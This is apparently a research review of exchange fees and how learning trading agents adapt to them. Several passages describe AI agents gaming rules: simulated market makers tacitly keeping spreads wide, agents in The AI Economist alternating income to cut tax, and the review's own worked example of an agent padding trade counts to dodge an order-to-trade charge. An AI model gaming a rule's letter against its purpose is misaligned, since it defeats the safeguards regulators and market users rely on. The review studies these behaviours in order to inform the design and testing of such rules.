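| 0 | None | 1.648 | 1.648 | 1.648 | 10.2 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.012 | 1.112 | 1.162 | 12.4 |
| 0.5 | None | 1.765 | 1.765 | 1.765 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.012 | 1.112 | 1.162 | 12.4 |
| 0.95 | None | 1.887 | 1.887 | 1.887 | 9.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 1.692 | 1.792 | 1.842 | 8.5 |
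| 0.95 | 0.2 | 1.007 | 1.207 | 1.257 | 11.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 1.004 | 1.304 | 1.354 | 11.0 |
| 0.99 | None | 1.887 | 1.887 | 1.887 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 1.848 | 1.948 | 1.998 | 7.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 1.840 | 2.040 | 2.090 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.023 | 1.523 | 1.573 | 9.1 |

With a discount factor of 0.95, a rebate of 0.2 ticks cut the taker's cost by a third. Raising the rebate to 0.3 ticks left takers worse off, because the quotes were already as narrow as the simulation allowed and the higher fee went to the makers.

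For market makers with a discount factor of 0.99, the same rebate of 0.2 raised the taker's cost by 11%. Quotes hardly moved, so takers paid the fee on top of a wide spread. Of the rebates Han reports for these makers, only the rebate of 0.5 narrowed the quotes.

With a rebate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95, both makers still quoted mainly at two ticks in 80% of the runs. The average of 1.692 across all runs suggests that in most of the others they had moved to one tick.

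Han concludes that regulators may need a minimum rebate as well as a maximum taker fee, but the simulation is too simple to show what the minimum should be in a real market. The planned American fee cap could instead lower rebates, cutting one like NYSE Arca's from 0.23 ticks to 0.03.

### Why the small rebate failed

The next table shows what one maker earns per period, counting both sides of the market. "Wide" means quoting mainly at two ticks and "narrow" mainly at one. Han states the exact figures. The approximate ones are a maker's receipts per order multiplied by its number of orders, for example 2 × 1.948 × 7.543, or about 29.4.

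| Rebate | Both wide | Narrow against a wide rival | Both narrow |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 34.2 | No more than 34.2 | 26.5 |
| 0.1 | About 29.4 | 32.0 | About 27.6 |
| 0.2 | About 27.0 | 34.4 | About 28.3 |

Without a rebate, each maker earns more by quoting wide, whether its rival quotes wide or narrow. Quoting wide is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and it also gives the two makers their highest joint profit. Because they give up no immediate profit by keeping spreads wide, even makers with a discount factor of zero, which ignore future profit, quoted 1.65 ticks away on average. A fee can narrow these quotes only if it makes quoting narrow more profitable than quoting wide.

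The rebate favors narrow quotes because they attract more orders and so collect more rebates. The taker fee also drives more customers away from wide quotes than from narrow ones. With a rebate of 0.2, orders per maker were about 27% lower than with no fee when both makers quoted wide, and about 11% lower when both quoted narrow.

At a rebate of 0.1, quoting wide is no longer an equilibrium, since a maker gains about 2.6 per period by undercutting a wide rival. Once the rival follows, though, each earns about 1.8 less than when both were wide. If the rival follows after one period and both then stay narrow, the undercutter's total gain is

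2.6 − 1.8 × γ ÷ (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. That is a gain of 0.8 with γ at 0.5, but a loss of 31.6 with γ at 0.95. A patient maker that expects its rival to follow would therefore stay wide. This fits Han's results, in which the less patient pairs moved to narrow quotes and most of the pairs with a factor of 0.95 did not. But Han didn't test how a trained maker responds when its rival undercuts, so poor exploration could also explain why they stayed wide.

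At a rebate of 0.2, a maker that undercuts gains about 7.4 per period while its rival stays wide. If the rival follows, both makers are still about 1.3 better off than if both had stayed wide, so even a patient maker should quote a narrow spread.

Makers with a discount factor of 0.99 nevertheless kept their spreads wide at that rebate, and earned less than they could have. This looks more like a failure to learn than successful cooperation. At that discount factor, a maker's estimate of the value of each action adds up roughly 100 periods of profit, or about 2,700 here, so a one-period gain of 7.4 is hard to detect.

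With this discount factor, makers earned more per order at a rebate of 0.1 than without one, but their total profit fell from about 34.1 to 29.4 because they traded less. Han's statement that makers can earn more with the rebate is therefore true only per order.

### Volatility, inventory and the number of makers

Han ran the remaining tests with a discount factor of 0.95. At a rebate of 0.2, makers received about 1.2 ticks per order when volatility was 0.2 or 0.4, but 2.10 when it was 0.6 and 2.13 when it was 1.0. The rebate no longer narrowed the quotes at the higher volatilities because customers in the simulation care less about the spread when prices are volatile. A larger rebate might narrow them again, but Han warns that the taker fee needed to pay for it could use up most of the saving.

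Makers penalized more heavily for changes in inventory also needed a larger rebate. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.3 increased their receipts per order from 1.21 to 1.96 ticks. Narrow quotes bring in more trades and therefore larger changes in inventory. A heavy penalty also makes undercutting on only one side of the market less rewarding, so a maker has fewer profitable ways to start competing.

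Adding makers narrowed quotes without any fee:

| Number of makers | Quote's distance from mid-price, no fee |
|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1.887 |
| 4 | 1.877 |
| 6 | 1.061 |
| 8 | 1.004 |

With eight makers, quotes are already about as narrow as they can be, so Han argues that a taker fee would only raise customers' costs. But adding makers may not always narrow spreads, since Han proves in another paper that learners without memory need not settle on the lowest spread even when there are infinitely many of them.

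Han also tried the reverse scheme, a taker-maker fee, with two makers. When makers paid 0.75 ticks per order and takers received 0.70, quotes stayed at about two ticks, but the taker's cost fell to 1.304 ticks. As on a real inverted exchange, the fee created a net price that fell between ticks.

Makers filled 15.7 orders each under this scheme, compared with 11.7 under the ordinary rebate of 0.2, although takers paid slightly more. This is probably because the formula for customer demand counts every quote in the book, including distant ones that rarely trade. The taker's rebate makes those distant quotes look cheaper too, so the extra trading probably comes from the formula.

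### What the simulation leaves out

Han's makers kept their Q-learning estimates in a table, whereas modern trading systems use neural networks, which may explore and generalise differently. Han arbitrarily chose the values that govern customer demand and suggests fitting them to market data. The published settings also don't quite match the results. Han's formula implies that, without a fee, two makers quoting mainly at two ticks should fill about 7.4 orders each, but Han reports 9.0. The direction of the results is therefore more useful than the exact rebate at which quotes narrowed.

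The makers never suffer adverse selection, because their reward ignores changes in the mid-price. This could matter a good deal. According to the review of earlier work in *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (Pastushkov, 2024), Colliard, Foucault and Lovo found that Q-learning market makers priced more competitively when they were more exposed to adverse selection.

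The makers can revise all their unfilled orders for free at the end of every period, so the simulation can't show how a message fee or an order-to-trade charge would affect them. Han also trained each pair under one fee from the start. A pair that had already settled on wide quotes might not respond the same way if an exchange introduced a rebate later.

### What newer studies confirm and dispute

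Newer studies examine whether learned agents reach uncompetitive prices, but not whether a rebate prevents this. Cont and Xiong (2024) trained market makers with deep reinforcement learning and found spreads above the competitive level, according to Pastushkov. Their result, which comes from a more advanced kind of learner than Han's, supports Han's finding that wide spreads can emerge without communication.

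Researchers still disagree about how the number of competing market makers affects prices. Pastushkov reports that Cartea and colleagues (2022) found competitive prices with as few as five competitors. With fewer, prices seemed to be uncompetitive only when the makers used the same algorithm and started learning at the same time. The makers also learned very slowly, and Cartea and colleagues concluded that regulators had little to worry about.

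Pastushkov's simulation often produced uncompetitive prices even with 100 learning traders. But those traders chose how much of their wealth to invest in an asset, and could keep its price low by all investing less. They did not compete by quoting spreads, so the result doesn't show that 100 market makers would keep spreads wide.

Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, report competition without collusion. They trained one market maker without a learning rival and then trained others against it. When tested separately under the same conditions, the first maker had an average spread of 4.96, and a profit-seeking maker trained against it averaged 4.19. A third maker, which they rewarded for reducing the first one's profit, also tightened average spreads. But they froze the first maker while the others trained, so it could not learn to cooperate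 with or punish them. The study shows how a newcomer learns to compete with a fixed rival, which is easier than breaking up collusion between makers that adapt to each other.

The type of learning and the tick size also matter. Onger and Foscari studied learners that, in the long run, could not have gained by consistently replacing any one of their quotes with another, which ordinary Q-learning doesn't guarantee. They proved that, under certain conditions, these learners' average prices approach the competitive level as the tick shrinks. In simulations with two market makers, quotes moved towards that level, though not steadily. A smaller tick might therefore narrow spreads without a rebate, but only if firms use learners of this kind.

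The best evidence of punishment comes from traders selling a large holding, not from market makers. In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) trained ten pairs of agents, each of which had to sell 100 units over ten periods. Selling quickly pushes the price down for both agents. All ten pairs learned to sell more slowly at first than in the competitive equilibrium, which lowered both agents' costs.

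The researchers then forced one agent to make a larger early sale that would have been profitable if the other had carried on as before. In all 10,000 test cases, the other agent responded by selling faster, which cost the first more than it had gained. The punishing agent could have earned more with a milder response, so it was not simply choosing the most profitable one. The agents had also tried competitive behaviour during training, which makes poor exploration a less likely explanation.

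Memory seems to matter for these results. In *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026), Koulouris and Campajola found that agents stayed close to the competitive benchmark when they saw only the current situation. Better-than-competitive outcomes became much more frequent and persistent when the agents could also use recent prices and their own past trades.

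In the punishment experiment, the two agents' own trades caused almost all the price movement, so each could easily detect what the other had done. A market maker on a busy exchange would find it harder to work out who had undercut it. But if market makers do learn to punish undercutting, a rebate would need to be larger than Han's one-period profits suggest, because it would have to make up for the profit lost to punishment as well as to the lower price.

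Learned agents can also distort prices without keeping spreads wide. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) models one learner representing all market makers and another representing all takers. Both own some of the asset and gain when its price rises, and their learning can keep the price above the level that outside news alone would produce. A maker-taker fee, which moves money from takers to makers, would not remove their shared interest in a higher price.

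## Can an agent cut its charge without becoming less harmful?

An agent can avoid an order-to-trade charge without sending fewer orders, because trading more also lowers its ratio. Researchers have seen mostly mild avoidance among human-designed algorithms, and regulators had intended some of it. A bigger weakness is that some dangerous behaviour takes very few messages, so a charge on messages barely affects it.

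### The incentive in the formula

An agent trained under the charge maximises

profit − f × max(0, O − R × T)

where O is its number of orders, T its number of trades, R the permitted ratio and f the fee. The harm it does depends on other things, such as whether its messages arrive in a burst and whether other agents are selling at the same moment. The agent gains nothing by reducing harm that doesn't show up in O or T.

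With f at 0.05 and R at 70, one more trade saves f × R, or 3.50, while the trader is above its limit. The agent therefore gains from any trade that loses less than 3.50. A trader with 100,000 orders and 1,000 trades could remove its charge in several ways:

| What the trader does | Orders | Trades | Charge |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Changes nothing | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Sends 30,000 fewer orders | 70,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
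| Reprices 429 waiting orders before they enter the book, so that they trade | 100,000 | 1,429 | 0 |
| Sends 435 extra market orders | 100,435 | 1,435 | 0 |

The last method requires six more trades because each new market order also counts as an order. In the last two rows, the exchange handles at least as many messages as before.

If the exchange counts trades of any size, extra trades can be very cheap. Buying one share and selling it across a two-cent spread, with a taker fee of 0.3 cents per trade, costs 2.6 cents and produces two trades. If the charge is in dollars, 218 of these round trips cost $5.67 and save $1,500.

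Below the limit, a trader with 40,000 orders and 1,000 trades can send another 30,000 in one busy minute without paying.

If a firm includes the charge in the agent's reward at each step, the agent can also find this trick more easily, because each extra trade raises its reward immediately. This is an inference from the formula, as nobody appears to have trained a trading agent under an order-to-trade charge.

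Human developers can make the same calculation. Jørgensen and colleagues expected successful high-frequency firms to build Oslo's fee into their algorithms and re-optimise them. But a developer can also consider how the exchange would react to hundreds of pointless trades, while an agent trained only on profit after fees would ignore that reaction.

### Which responses have researchers seen?

| Response | Human-designed algorithms | Simulated learners | Effect |
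|:---|:---|:---|:---|
| Fewer orders | Seen in Canada, probably in Oslo | Not tested | Intended |
| Extra trades to raise the allowance | No clear sign | Not tested | Leaves the message load in place |
| Fewer but larger orders | Inferred | Inferred | Intended if the aim is to save capacity |
| Orders moved into an exempt price band | Probably seen in India | Not tested | Intended, but saves no capacity |
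| Orders moved into an exempt role | Inferred | Inferred | Useful if the role carries a real duty to quote |
| Activity moved to another market | Seen in India | Not tested | Depends on the other market |
| Trading for rebates | Brokers believed it was happening | Narrower quotes seen; pointless trades inferred | Narrower quotes are intended; pointless trades mislead |
| Activity shifted between periods | No clear sign in Oslo | Seen with an income tax | Depends on the formula |

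India's 2009 charge, which covered every order in the derivatives market, gave traders a reason to make extra trades. In the futures on India's fifty leading companies, the average number of trades a day fell from about 7,150 to 6,680, according to the first draft by Aggarwal and colleagues. The fall could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that traders were adding trades. The average trade became about 15% smaller, as it would if traders had split their trades to raise the count, but this is weak evidence because the count did not rise.

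There is better evidence that traders moved orders into an exempt band. The 2012 charge exempted orders within 1% of the last price. In the final version of their paper, Aggarwal and colleagues found that the proportion of futures orders outside this band then fell by 13 percentage points relative to similar companies. But the proportion also fell by nine points in the companies' own shares, where no charge applied. Either something else caused much of the change or firms ran the same programs in both markets.

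When the regulator doubled the charge in 2013, daily order messages in each of the leading futures rose from about 1.5 million to 1.8 million. Aggarwal and colleagues suggested in the first draft that traders had adapted by working mostly within the exemptions. The regulator had wanted to protect orders near the market price, so working this way obeys the rule as much as it avoids it. But it doesn't reduce the load on the exchange, and traders can still place and cancel a burst of orders inside the exempt price band without being charged.

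The 2009 charge pushed some order traffic from futures into shares. Most of the increase in shares came from firms trading on their own account and from the mixed group of informal fund managers and retail investors. Aggarwal and colleagues concluded that these traders had moved strategies with high order-to-trade ratios to the cheaper market. The move did no obvious damage, since market depth in shares also rose.

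An agent could also cut its charge by moving between exchanges. Khomyn and Putniņš (2017), in an earlier version of their paper on order-to-trade ratios, warned that taxes on messages would make competition between trading venues uneven. If every exchange had the same limit, an agent would save most by leaving the small ones, where ratios are naturally high. That would reduce duplicate quotes but strengthen the largest exchange.

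An agent can't register itself for an exempt role such as designated market maker, so its firm would have to register. Unless the exchange checks which orders belong to that role, the firm could run other strategies under the same exemption.

Rebates can add to the incentive to trade. A rebate of 0.23 cents a share pays 23 cents on a trade of 100 shares, but a trader above its limit also saves $3.50 of the charge by making that trade, about fifteen times as much. Han's simulated market makers quoted narrower spreads when the rebate was large enough, which is the intended effect of a rebate. Nobody has shown a learned agent trading only to collect fees or raise its allowance.

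### Learned agents that avoided an income tax

The closest evidence of learned agents gaming a charge comes from a simulated economy. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained groups of four or ten agents to gather wood and stone, trade and build houses. Each agent's reward rose with its income after tax and fell with the work it did. A session lasted ten tax years of 100 steps. Agents paid tax on each year's income, and the simulation shared the revenue equally among them.

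Agents with high incomes learned to alternate between years of high and low income, which lowered their total tax. They did this when a trained "planner" set the tax rates. According to *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier paper on the same simulation, they also did it under a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Both schedules had relatively low rates on the highest incomes. Zheng and colleagues did not see this behaviour under a version of the US federal income tax, whose rates rise with income.

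If the tax rate falls as earnings rise, an agent can pay less by alternating between high and low years. Suppose the tax is 40% on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 10% on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in total, while one that earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 50. If the two rates are swapped, the steady agent pays 20 and the alternating agent still pays 50, so alternating no longer helps.

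An order-to-trade charge without a cap resembles a tax with rising rates. A trader that makes 1,000 trades a day and sends 100,000 orders one day and 20,000 the next pays 1,500. If it splits the same 120,000 orders evenly between the two days, it pays nothing. An agent that learned to avoid this charge would spread its orders more evenly, which would help the exchange. Jørgensen and colleagues similarly compare the charge to road tolls, whose main purpose is to move drivers out of the rush hour.

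The daily cap in Milan had the opposite effect, because traders could pay less by concentrating their orders in a single day. A member with 1,000 trades a day who sent 300,000 orders on each of two days would have paid the €1,000 cap twice, or €2,000 in total. If the member had sent 500,000 orders on one day and 100,000 on the other, it would have paid only €1,000.

The simulated economy made this kind of avoidance easier to learn than a real market would. The agents could see the tax rates, had trained under many sets of rates and were billed every 100 steps. They could also choose when to work, while a market maker can't choose which day news arrives.

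With four agents, the planner's tax still raised one measure of social welfare by 8% compared with the Saez tax, even though the agents gamed it. But the planner had learned alongside the agents and adjusted its rates to their behaviour, whereas exchanges usually leave a charge's formula unchanged for years.

### Harm that takes few messages

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three language models a holding of 300 shares and an unsourced report that the company was under investigation. One model sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold every time. Each sale was for all or nearly all of the shares.

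Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in a share worth $100, with agents that followed these measured decisions. Without agents, the false report lowered the price by 0.1%. With 400 agents, the price fell by about 9.6% on average, and by at least 5% in every run. Each agent sold its whole holding in one order, and all the orders arrived within four minutes.

There were at most 400 orders in 240 seconds, or fewer than two a second. Every order led to a trade, so each agent had an order-to-trade ratio of 1. A charge that began at a ratio of 70 would have cost the agents nothing. A flat fee of five cents would have been trivial on a sale worth nearly $30,000. The investors lost 5.2% of their holdings on average, about $1,560 each. Wang and Saxena didn't test a charge on orders, but one of ordinary size would almost certainly have made no difference.

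The agents could also do damage without a false report. In a separate test, a large sale by another trader lowered the price by 9.2%. When 400 agents based on the model DeepSeek took part, the fall grew to 17.3%, because they tended to sell once the price had dropped and their holdings had lost money. Agents based on a model that ignored price changes made no difference to the fall.

With 200 agents, the false report crashed the market in roughly nine out of ten runs when each agent sold in one order, and in none when each split its sale into four. With 400 agents, the market crashed every time even when they split their sales. A flat message fee gives agents a slight reason to send one large order instead of four small ones, but an order-to-trade charge doesn't, because each small trade adds to the allowance.

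These results depend on how closely the agents' timing matched. When each agent decided on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of runs, although 600 still did so in 97%. The agents' decisions came from a language model's answers to a prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that agents trained on trading profits would sell together.

The controls that worked responded to prices and losses. One rule froze new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall, without waiting for the language model's output. It reduced the average fall after the false report from about 9.6% to 1.1%. In a calm market, it also caused false alarms, ranging from 0.6 an hour with DeepSeek agents to 2.4 with Gemini agents. But a stop-loss, which sold an agent's shares once it had lost 3%, made the falls much worse. Each wave of sales triggered the next, and prices fell by more than half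 in 400 of 450 shocks.

### How strong are the replies to this worry?

Avoidance costs money, which limits how far an agent will take it. In Oslo, an order had to trade for at least 500 kroner to raise the allowance. A trader who accepts the best available price pays about half the spread compared with the mid-price. Using the average spreads that Jørgensen and colleagues report for autumn 2012, the cost of an extra trade would have been:

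| Companies, by market value | Average spread | Cost of a 500-kroner trade | Saving on the charge |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Largest quarter | 0.65% | 1.63 kroner | 3.50 kroner |
| Next quarter | 1.71% | 4.28 kroner | 3.50 kroner |

In the largest companies, about 430 extra trades would have cost 700 kroner and saved 1,500, before trading fees. In the next group, paying the charge would have been cheaper. Even where the trick worked, sending too many orders would not have been free. If an extra trade costs k, the lowest price at which the trader can send an excess order is roughly

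the smaller of f and k ÷ R

In the largest companies, the effective charge per order is 1.63 ÷ 70, or about 0.023 kroner, compared with the official 0.05. The charge would still have discouraged orders worth less than 0.023 kroner to the trader. An exchange can close the gap by raising the minimum trade size or lowering the permitted ratio. At a ratio of 20, an extra trade saves only one krone, but a larger number of honest market makers would also exceed the limit.

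Exchanges and regulators can change the formula if traders learn to avoid the charge. India cut its charge in 2010, replaced it in 2012 and doubled it in 2013. Its temporary trading bans apparently cost repeat offenders far more than the fee, according to the first draft by Aggarwal and colleagues. But even the shorter gap between these changes, from 2012 to 2013, was nearly eleven months, and an agent that learns while it trades could adapt much sooner.

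Firms can also reduce a charge by arguing for a different rule instead of relying on their algorithms. Rediff's *Sebi Tweaks Algorithmic Trading Penalty Framework* (2026) reports that India's regulator widened its exemptions in 2026 after hearing from exchanges and market participants. The change spared ordinary options trading, but wider exemptions can also make a charge easier to avoid.

The law deters some forms of avoidance. American and European rules forbid traders to create a false impression of activity by trading with themselves. Small trades with other people are harder to classify, because the shares change owners and the trader loses money. Intent would also be hard to prove if nobody at the firm had planned the trades. Still, hundreds of one-share round trips are easy to spot, and if an exchange asked about them, the firm would be under pressure to change its agent.

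Firms also have duties that apply whatever kind of program they use. As Wang and Saxena explain, the US requires brokers with market access to block orders above preset credit or capital limits. EU rules require firms to check orders before they reach the market and to have a "kill" function that can cancel all of the firm's unexecuted orders.

Wang and Saxena found that published designs for language-model traders fall short of this standard. None of the 15 academic designs they reviewed described a way to halt trading independently of the model. These were research prototypes, and none of the seven with released code could send an order to a broker. A firm that used one would have to build that connection and could add the controls.

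The duties work better against one faulty program than against many ordinary ones. If 400 investors at different brokers each sell 300 shares, every order could fall within its broker's limits. The danger comes from the agents' combined selling, for which no single firm is responsible.

### Would a flat message fee be harder to avoid?

A flat message fee is an order-to-trade charge with a permitted ratio of zero. Extra trades don't reduce the fee, so the agent has no reason to make them for that purpose. It also has no free allowance to use up in a busy minute, and it can't offset a busy day with a quiet one.

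An agent can still get around the fee by moving to another exchange or combining several orders into one. It can also use pegged orders, which the exchange updates itself, though the exchange would still have to publish every change. Canada's experience suggests that a flat fee reduces traffic, but fast traders there also traded less after it began.

The main drawback is the cost to honest market makers. Suppose a market maker sends m messages for each trade of n shares and pays f per message. To recover the fee, it needs another f × m ÷ n per share on each side of its quote, so the spread widens by

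2 × f × m ÷ n

The table applies this to trades of 100 shares, using the average order-to-trade ratios that Khomyn and Putniņš later reported for American markets. It assumes that the market maker has an average ratio and doesn't change how often it updates its quotes.

| Instrument | Messages per trade | Wider spread at 0.1 cents a message | Wider spread at 1 cent a message |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
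| Average stock | 17 | 0.03 cents | 0.34 cents |
| Average exchange-traded fund | 349 | 0.7 cents | 7 cents |

A fee that investors would hardly notice in an average stock could make a fund much more expensive to trade. A market maker would probably send fewer updates and widen its spread by less than the table shows. Its customers would still bear part of the cost, as they seem to have done in Canada.

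In Zheng and colleagues' simulated economy, a charge also affected agents who didn't pay it. When the tax rate on high incomes rose, the most skilled agent bought fewer materials, and the two least skilled agents earned less from selling them, although their incomes were too low for the higher rate to apply.

An exchange could protect market makers in funds with a lower fee or an exemption, but agents would then have a reason to move their orders into whichever category was charged less.

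## How can a charge be tested on agents that adapt to it?

A useful way to test a charge is to train already-trained agents further under it, then compare them with identical agents given the same extra training without it. Wu and colleagues ran this kind of test on a different rule, which steers customers towards market makers with better prices. Nobody appears to have run one on a message fee, an order-to-trade charge or a minimum resting time.

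### Why frozen agents mislead

The easiest test is to take a trained agent, stop its training and switch on the charge. This measures only the rule's mechanical effect, before anyone responds to it. Under a message fee, a frozen agent pays the fee but doesn't send fewer messages, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that fees deter nothing.

A minimum resting time looks far more effective in the same test because the exchange enforces it. The agent's early cancellations fail from the start, whether or not it has learned anything. A comparison on frozen agents would therefore favour resting times over fees, regardless of how traders would eventually respond to each.

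*Reinforcement Learning in Agent-Based Market Simulation* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared agents that stopped learning after training with copies that kept learning. The simulated market consisted of four market makers and ten traders using market orders. They trained for ten hours and then traded for another ten. In one test, an extra program repeatedly sold 30,000 shares a second for five seconds and then paused for 400 seconds.

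After each burst of selling, prices returned to their old level in the frozen market but recovered only partly in the market that kept learning. The partial recovery is closer to what happens after large sales in real markets. The market makers that kept learning had also begun to quote lower and further from the mid-price when the order book was lopsided.

Extreme price moves differed as well. Kurtosis measures how much more common they are than in a normal distribution, which scores zero here:

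| Price changes over | Real shares | Frozen agents | Agents still learning |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| One second | 92 | 143 | 10 |
| Two minutes | 2.4 | 54 | 3.8 |

The market with frozen agents had far too many extreme moves over two minutes, and the market with learning agents had too few over one second. The number of crashes could therefore depend as much on whether the agents were still learning as on the rule being tested.

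### A test with re-adaptation

Wu and colleagues used a simulated market in which ten market makers each choose how far from a reference price to quote, from one to seven ticks. Customers normally go to each market maker equally often, whatever it quotes. In about one decision in five, the exchange announces that it will send some customers to the tightest quotes. A market maker that undercuts the other nine by three ticks then gets roughly half the customers instead of a tenth.

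The exchange tries to do this in calm periods, when risk is a poor excuse for a wide spread. It judges how calm the market is from recent public prices. The question was whether choosing these moments worked better than choosing them at random, once the market makers had adapted. The procedure had four steps:

1. Train 20 separate populations of ten market makers for 384 sessions without the rule.
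2. Save each population and make one copy for every version of the rule.
3. Train each copy for another 96 sessions under its own version.
4. Run all the copies through the same ten price paths, and compare copies that came from the same population.

Every version that changed only the timing used the same set of intervention strengths on each price path, in a different order, so that no version could do better just by intervening more.

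Two more versions each disrupted one part of the rule. In one, the market makers saw the previous announcement instead of the current one. In the other, the exchange gave each market maker the customers that a different market maker had earned with its quote. The next table shows how much each change raised the low-risk trading cost, which is the average distance from the reference price at which customers traded in calm periods.

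| Change to the rule | Rise in low-risk cost (ticks) | Populations in which cost rose |
|:---|---:|---:|
| Random timing | 0.040 | 20 of 20 |
| Timing at regular intervals | 0.060 | 20 of 20 |
| Out-of-date announcement | 0.034 | 20 of 20 |
| Customers sent to the wrong market maker | 0.224 | 20 of 20 |

The gain from good timing is less than 1% of a cost of about 6.3 ticks, and the researchers could detect it only because they compared copies of the same population. Costs varied between populations by about 0.08 ticks, twice the size of the effect. With 20 unrelated populations for each version, the margin of error would have been about 0.05 ticks, larger than the effect. Pairing the copies cut the margin to 0.004 ticks. Matching that precision without pairing would take roughly 3,200 populations per version.

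### Who paid for the gain

Better timing moved interventions out of volatile periods and into calm ones, so customers who traded in volatile periods lost some of their protection.

| Period | Cost with random timing (ticks) | Cost with chosen timing (ticks) | Change in customers' total bill |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low-risk | 6.347 | 6.307 | −47.9 |
| High-risk | 6.309 | 6.440 | +66.1 |
| All | 6.342 | 6.351 | +18.1 |

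Customers as a whole paid slightly more. The chosen timing is worthwhile only for an exchange that weighs costs in calm periods more than 1.38 times (66.1/47.9) as heavily as costs in volatile ones. An exchange worried about crashes would probably give more weight to costs in volatile periods. A test of message charges also needs to measure calm and volatile periods separately, because a charge could narrow spreads on calm days and widen them on volatile ones.

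### Did the result hold elsewhere?

In the main experiment, only a small added part of each market maker's program learned to respond to the rule, while the rest stayed fixed. Wu and colleagues repeated the test with agents whose entire program could change. When those agents trained with a shared evaluator that had information about all of them, chosen timing still lowered the low-risk cost by 0.114 ticks, but with a margin of error of 0.080. When each agent learned independently, the average effect was still favourable but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

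The independent learners are the closest match to a real market, because rival trading firms don't share an evaluator, but the evidence for them is the weakest. The extra training also lasted only a quarter as long as the original, and the researchers did not check what would happen if it continued.

The low-risk gain was 0.024 ticks with five market makers and 0.112 with twenty. It also persisted when a small share of customers always followed the best quote. High-risk costs rose in all of these variations, though the overall cost fell in most of them. The gain reversed when the exchange intervened very rarely.

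The researchers also forced one market maker to undercut the others for a short time. It usually went back to wide quotes within ten decisions, and its rivals did not detectably punish it. This suggests that the wide quotes came from poor incentives or poor learning rather than a cartel, at least in this market.

### What carries over to a message charge

The effect sizes from this test don't apply to a charge, because the rule rewards good quotes with more customers and takes no money from anyone. The market makers also pay nothing to change their quotes. Prices follow a path that the agents can't influence, so the market can't crash.

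The method also works for agents that adapt. An exchange can fix a fee in advance, but the total it collects depends on how the agents respond. The researcher can therefore match the charges only at the start, before any agent adapts, and should treat the amount paid afterwards as an outcome of the test.

An exchange could also break the link between an agent's messages and its bill by charging it for another agent's messages. If agents cut their messages just as much as they do under the real charge, the incentive can't be the reason, and the cause must be something else, such as lower profits or the extra training. Showing agents yesterday's order and trade counts would test how much they need up-to-date information to respond to a ratio charge.

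### An earlier study of market rules

Researchers have already used learning agents to study exchange rules. *Order book regulatory impact on stock market quality* (Lussange and Gutkin, 2023) simulated 500 agents that learned to forecast prices and trade a single stock over about eleven years. The study varied the tick size and the number of frequent traders, but did not test a message charge.

Lussange and Gutkin found that smaller ticks made prices more volatile and spreads wider. Their paper's conclusion attributes these effects to larger ticks, which contradicts its abstract and results. They cite an American trial from 2016 to 2018 as support, but they describe it backwards. The trial raised the tick for some smaller companies from one cent to five, so the wider spreads that followed are evidence against their finding.

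In the model, more frequent trading narrowed spreads and reduced short-term volatility, but it increased volatility over six months and left the number of crashes about the same. The "high-frequency" agents plan one to two weeks ahead because the researchers fitted the model to daily prices, so the study provides no evidence about orders that last half a second. It is best read as an early demonstration that a whole population of learning agents can be used to test rules.

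### Gaps in current simulators

Newer simulators handle individual messages, but each lacks something needed to test message charges. Wu and colleagues used ABIDES, which simulates an exchange message by message. *EvoMarket* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes ABIDES's design as centred on one asset within one day. Testing a charge that the exchange adds up over a month, as in Oslo, would need a longer simulation.

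*JaxMARL-HFT* (Mohl, Li and colleagues, 2025) made training up to 240 times faster by running thousands of markets at once on a graphics chip. Several agents can learn together while the simulator replays real orders, 400 million in the main demonstration. Two features would have to change before it could be used to test a charge. The simulator automatically cancels an agent's unfilled orders at each step unless the new order is at the same price, but in a test of deterrence the agent must decide whether to cancel. It also shuffles the agents' messages at random, so no agent can gain by being faster.

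Another problem is that replayed traders can't react. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026), which builds on the same simulator, acknowledges that the recorded traders never reprice or withdraw in response to the agents. Its simulation also has no trading fees. If a message fee drove the learned market makers out of such a simulation, the recorded orders would keep arriving, and the simulation might not show a crash that would have followed in a real market.

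EvoMarket covers many stocks over several days and can delay messages. To stay realistic, it repeatedly compares its order book with the historical one and adds orders to close the gap. That could erase the effect of a charge. Suppose a fee leads market makers to cut the quantity on offer from 1,000 shares to 700. The simulator would add the missing 300 back. Zhong and colleagues allow for this by making the historical target less precise when an experiment injects orders, but a fee injects no orders. A researcher would have to switch the correction off once the fee began.

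Speed alone won't fill these gaps. *KineticSim* (2026) is another fast simulator, but it leaves continuous order books and multi-agent learning to future work. Yao and colleagues built a market without replayed orders, so its prices can crash. But half of each market maker's reward depends on supplying a target share of the quotes, which would keep the market maker quoting even when a charge had made quoting unprofitable.

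### An experiment that could settle the question

The experiment needs a market in which learned agents set the prices and a burst of messages delays everyone. Without those delays, the simulation would leave out much of the harm that message charges are meant to reduce. Each agent should train independently, choose when to cancel its orders, and be rewarded for profit after all fees. It should see the current charge and its own order and trade counts. Ordinary trading fees should apply in every version of the experiment, since Jain and colleagues point out that agents otherwise learn to make artificial profits from free round trips.

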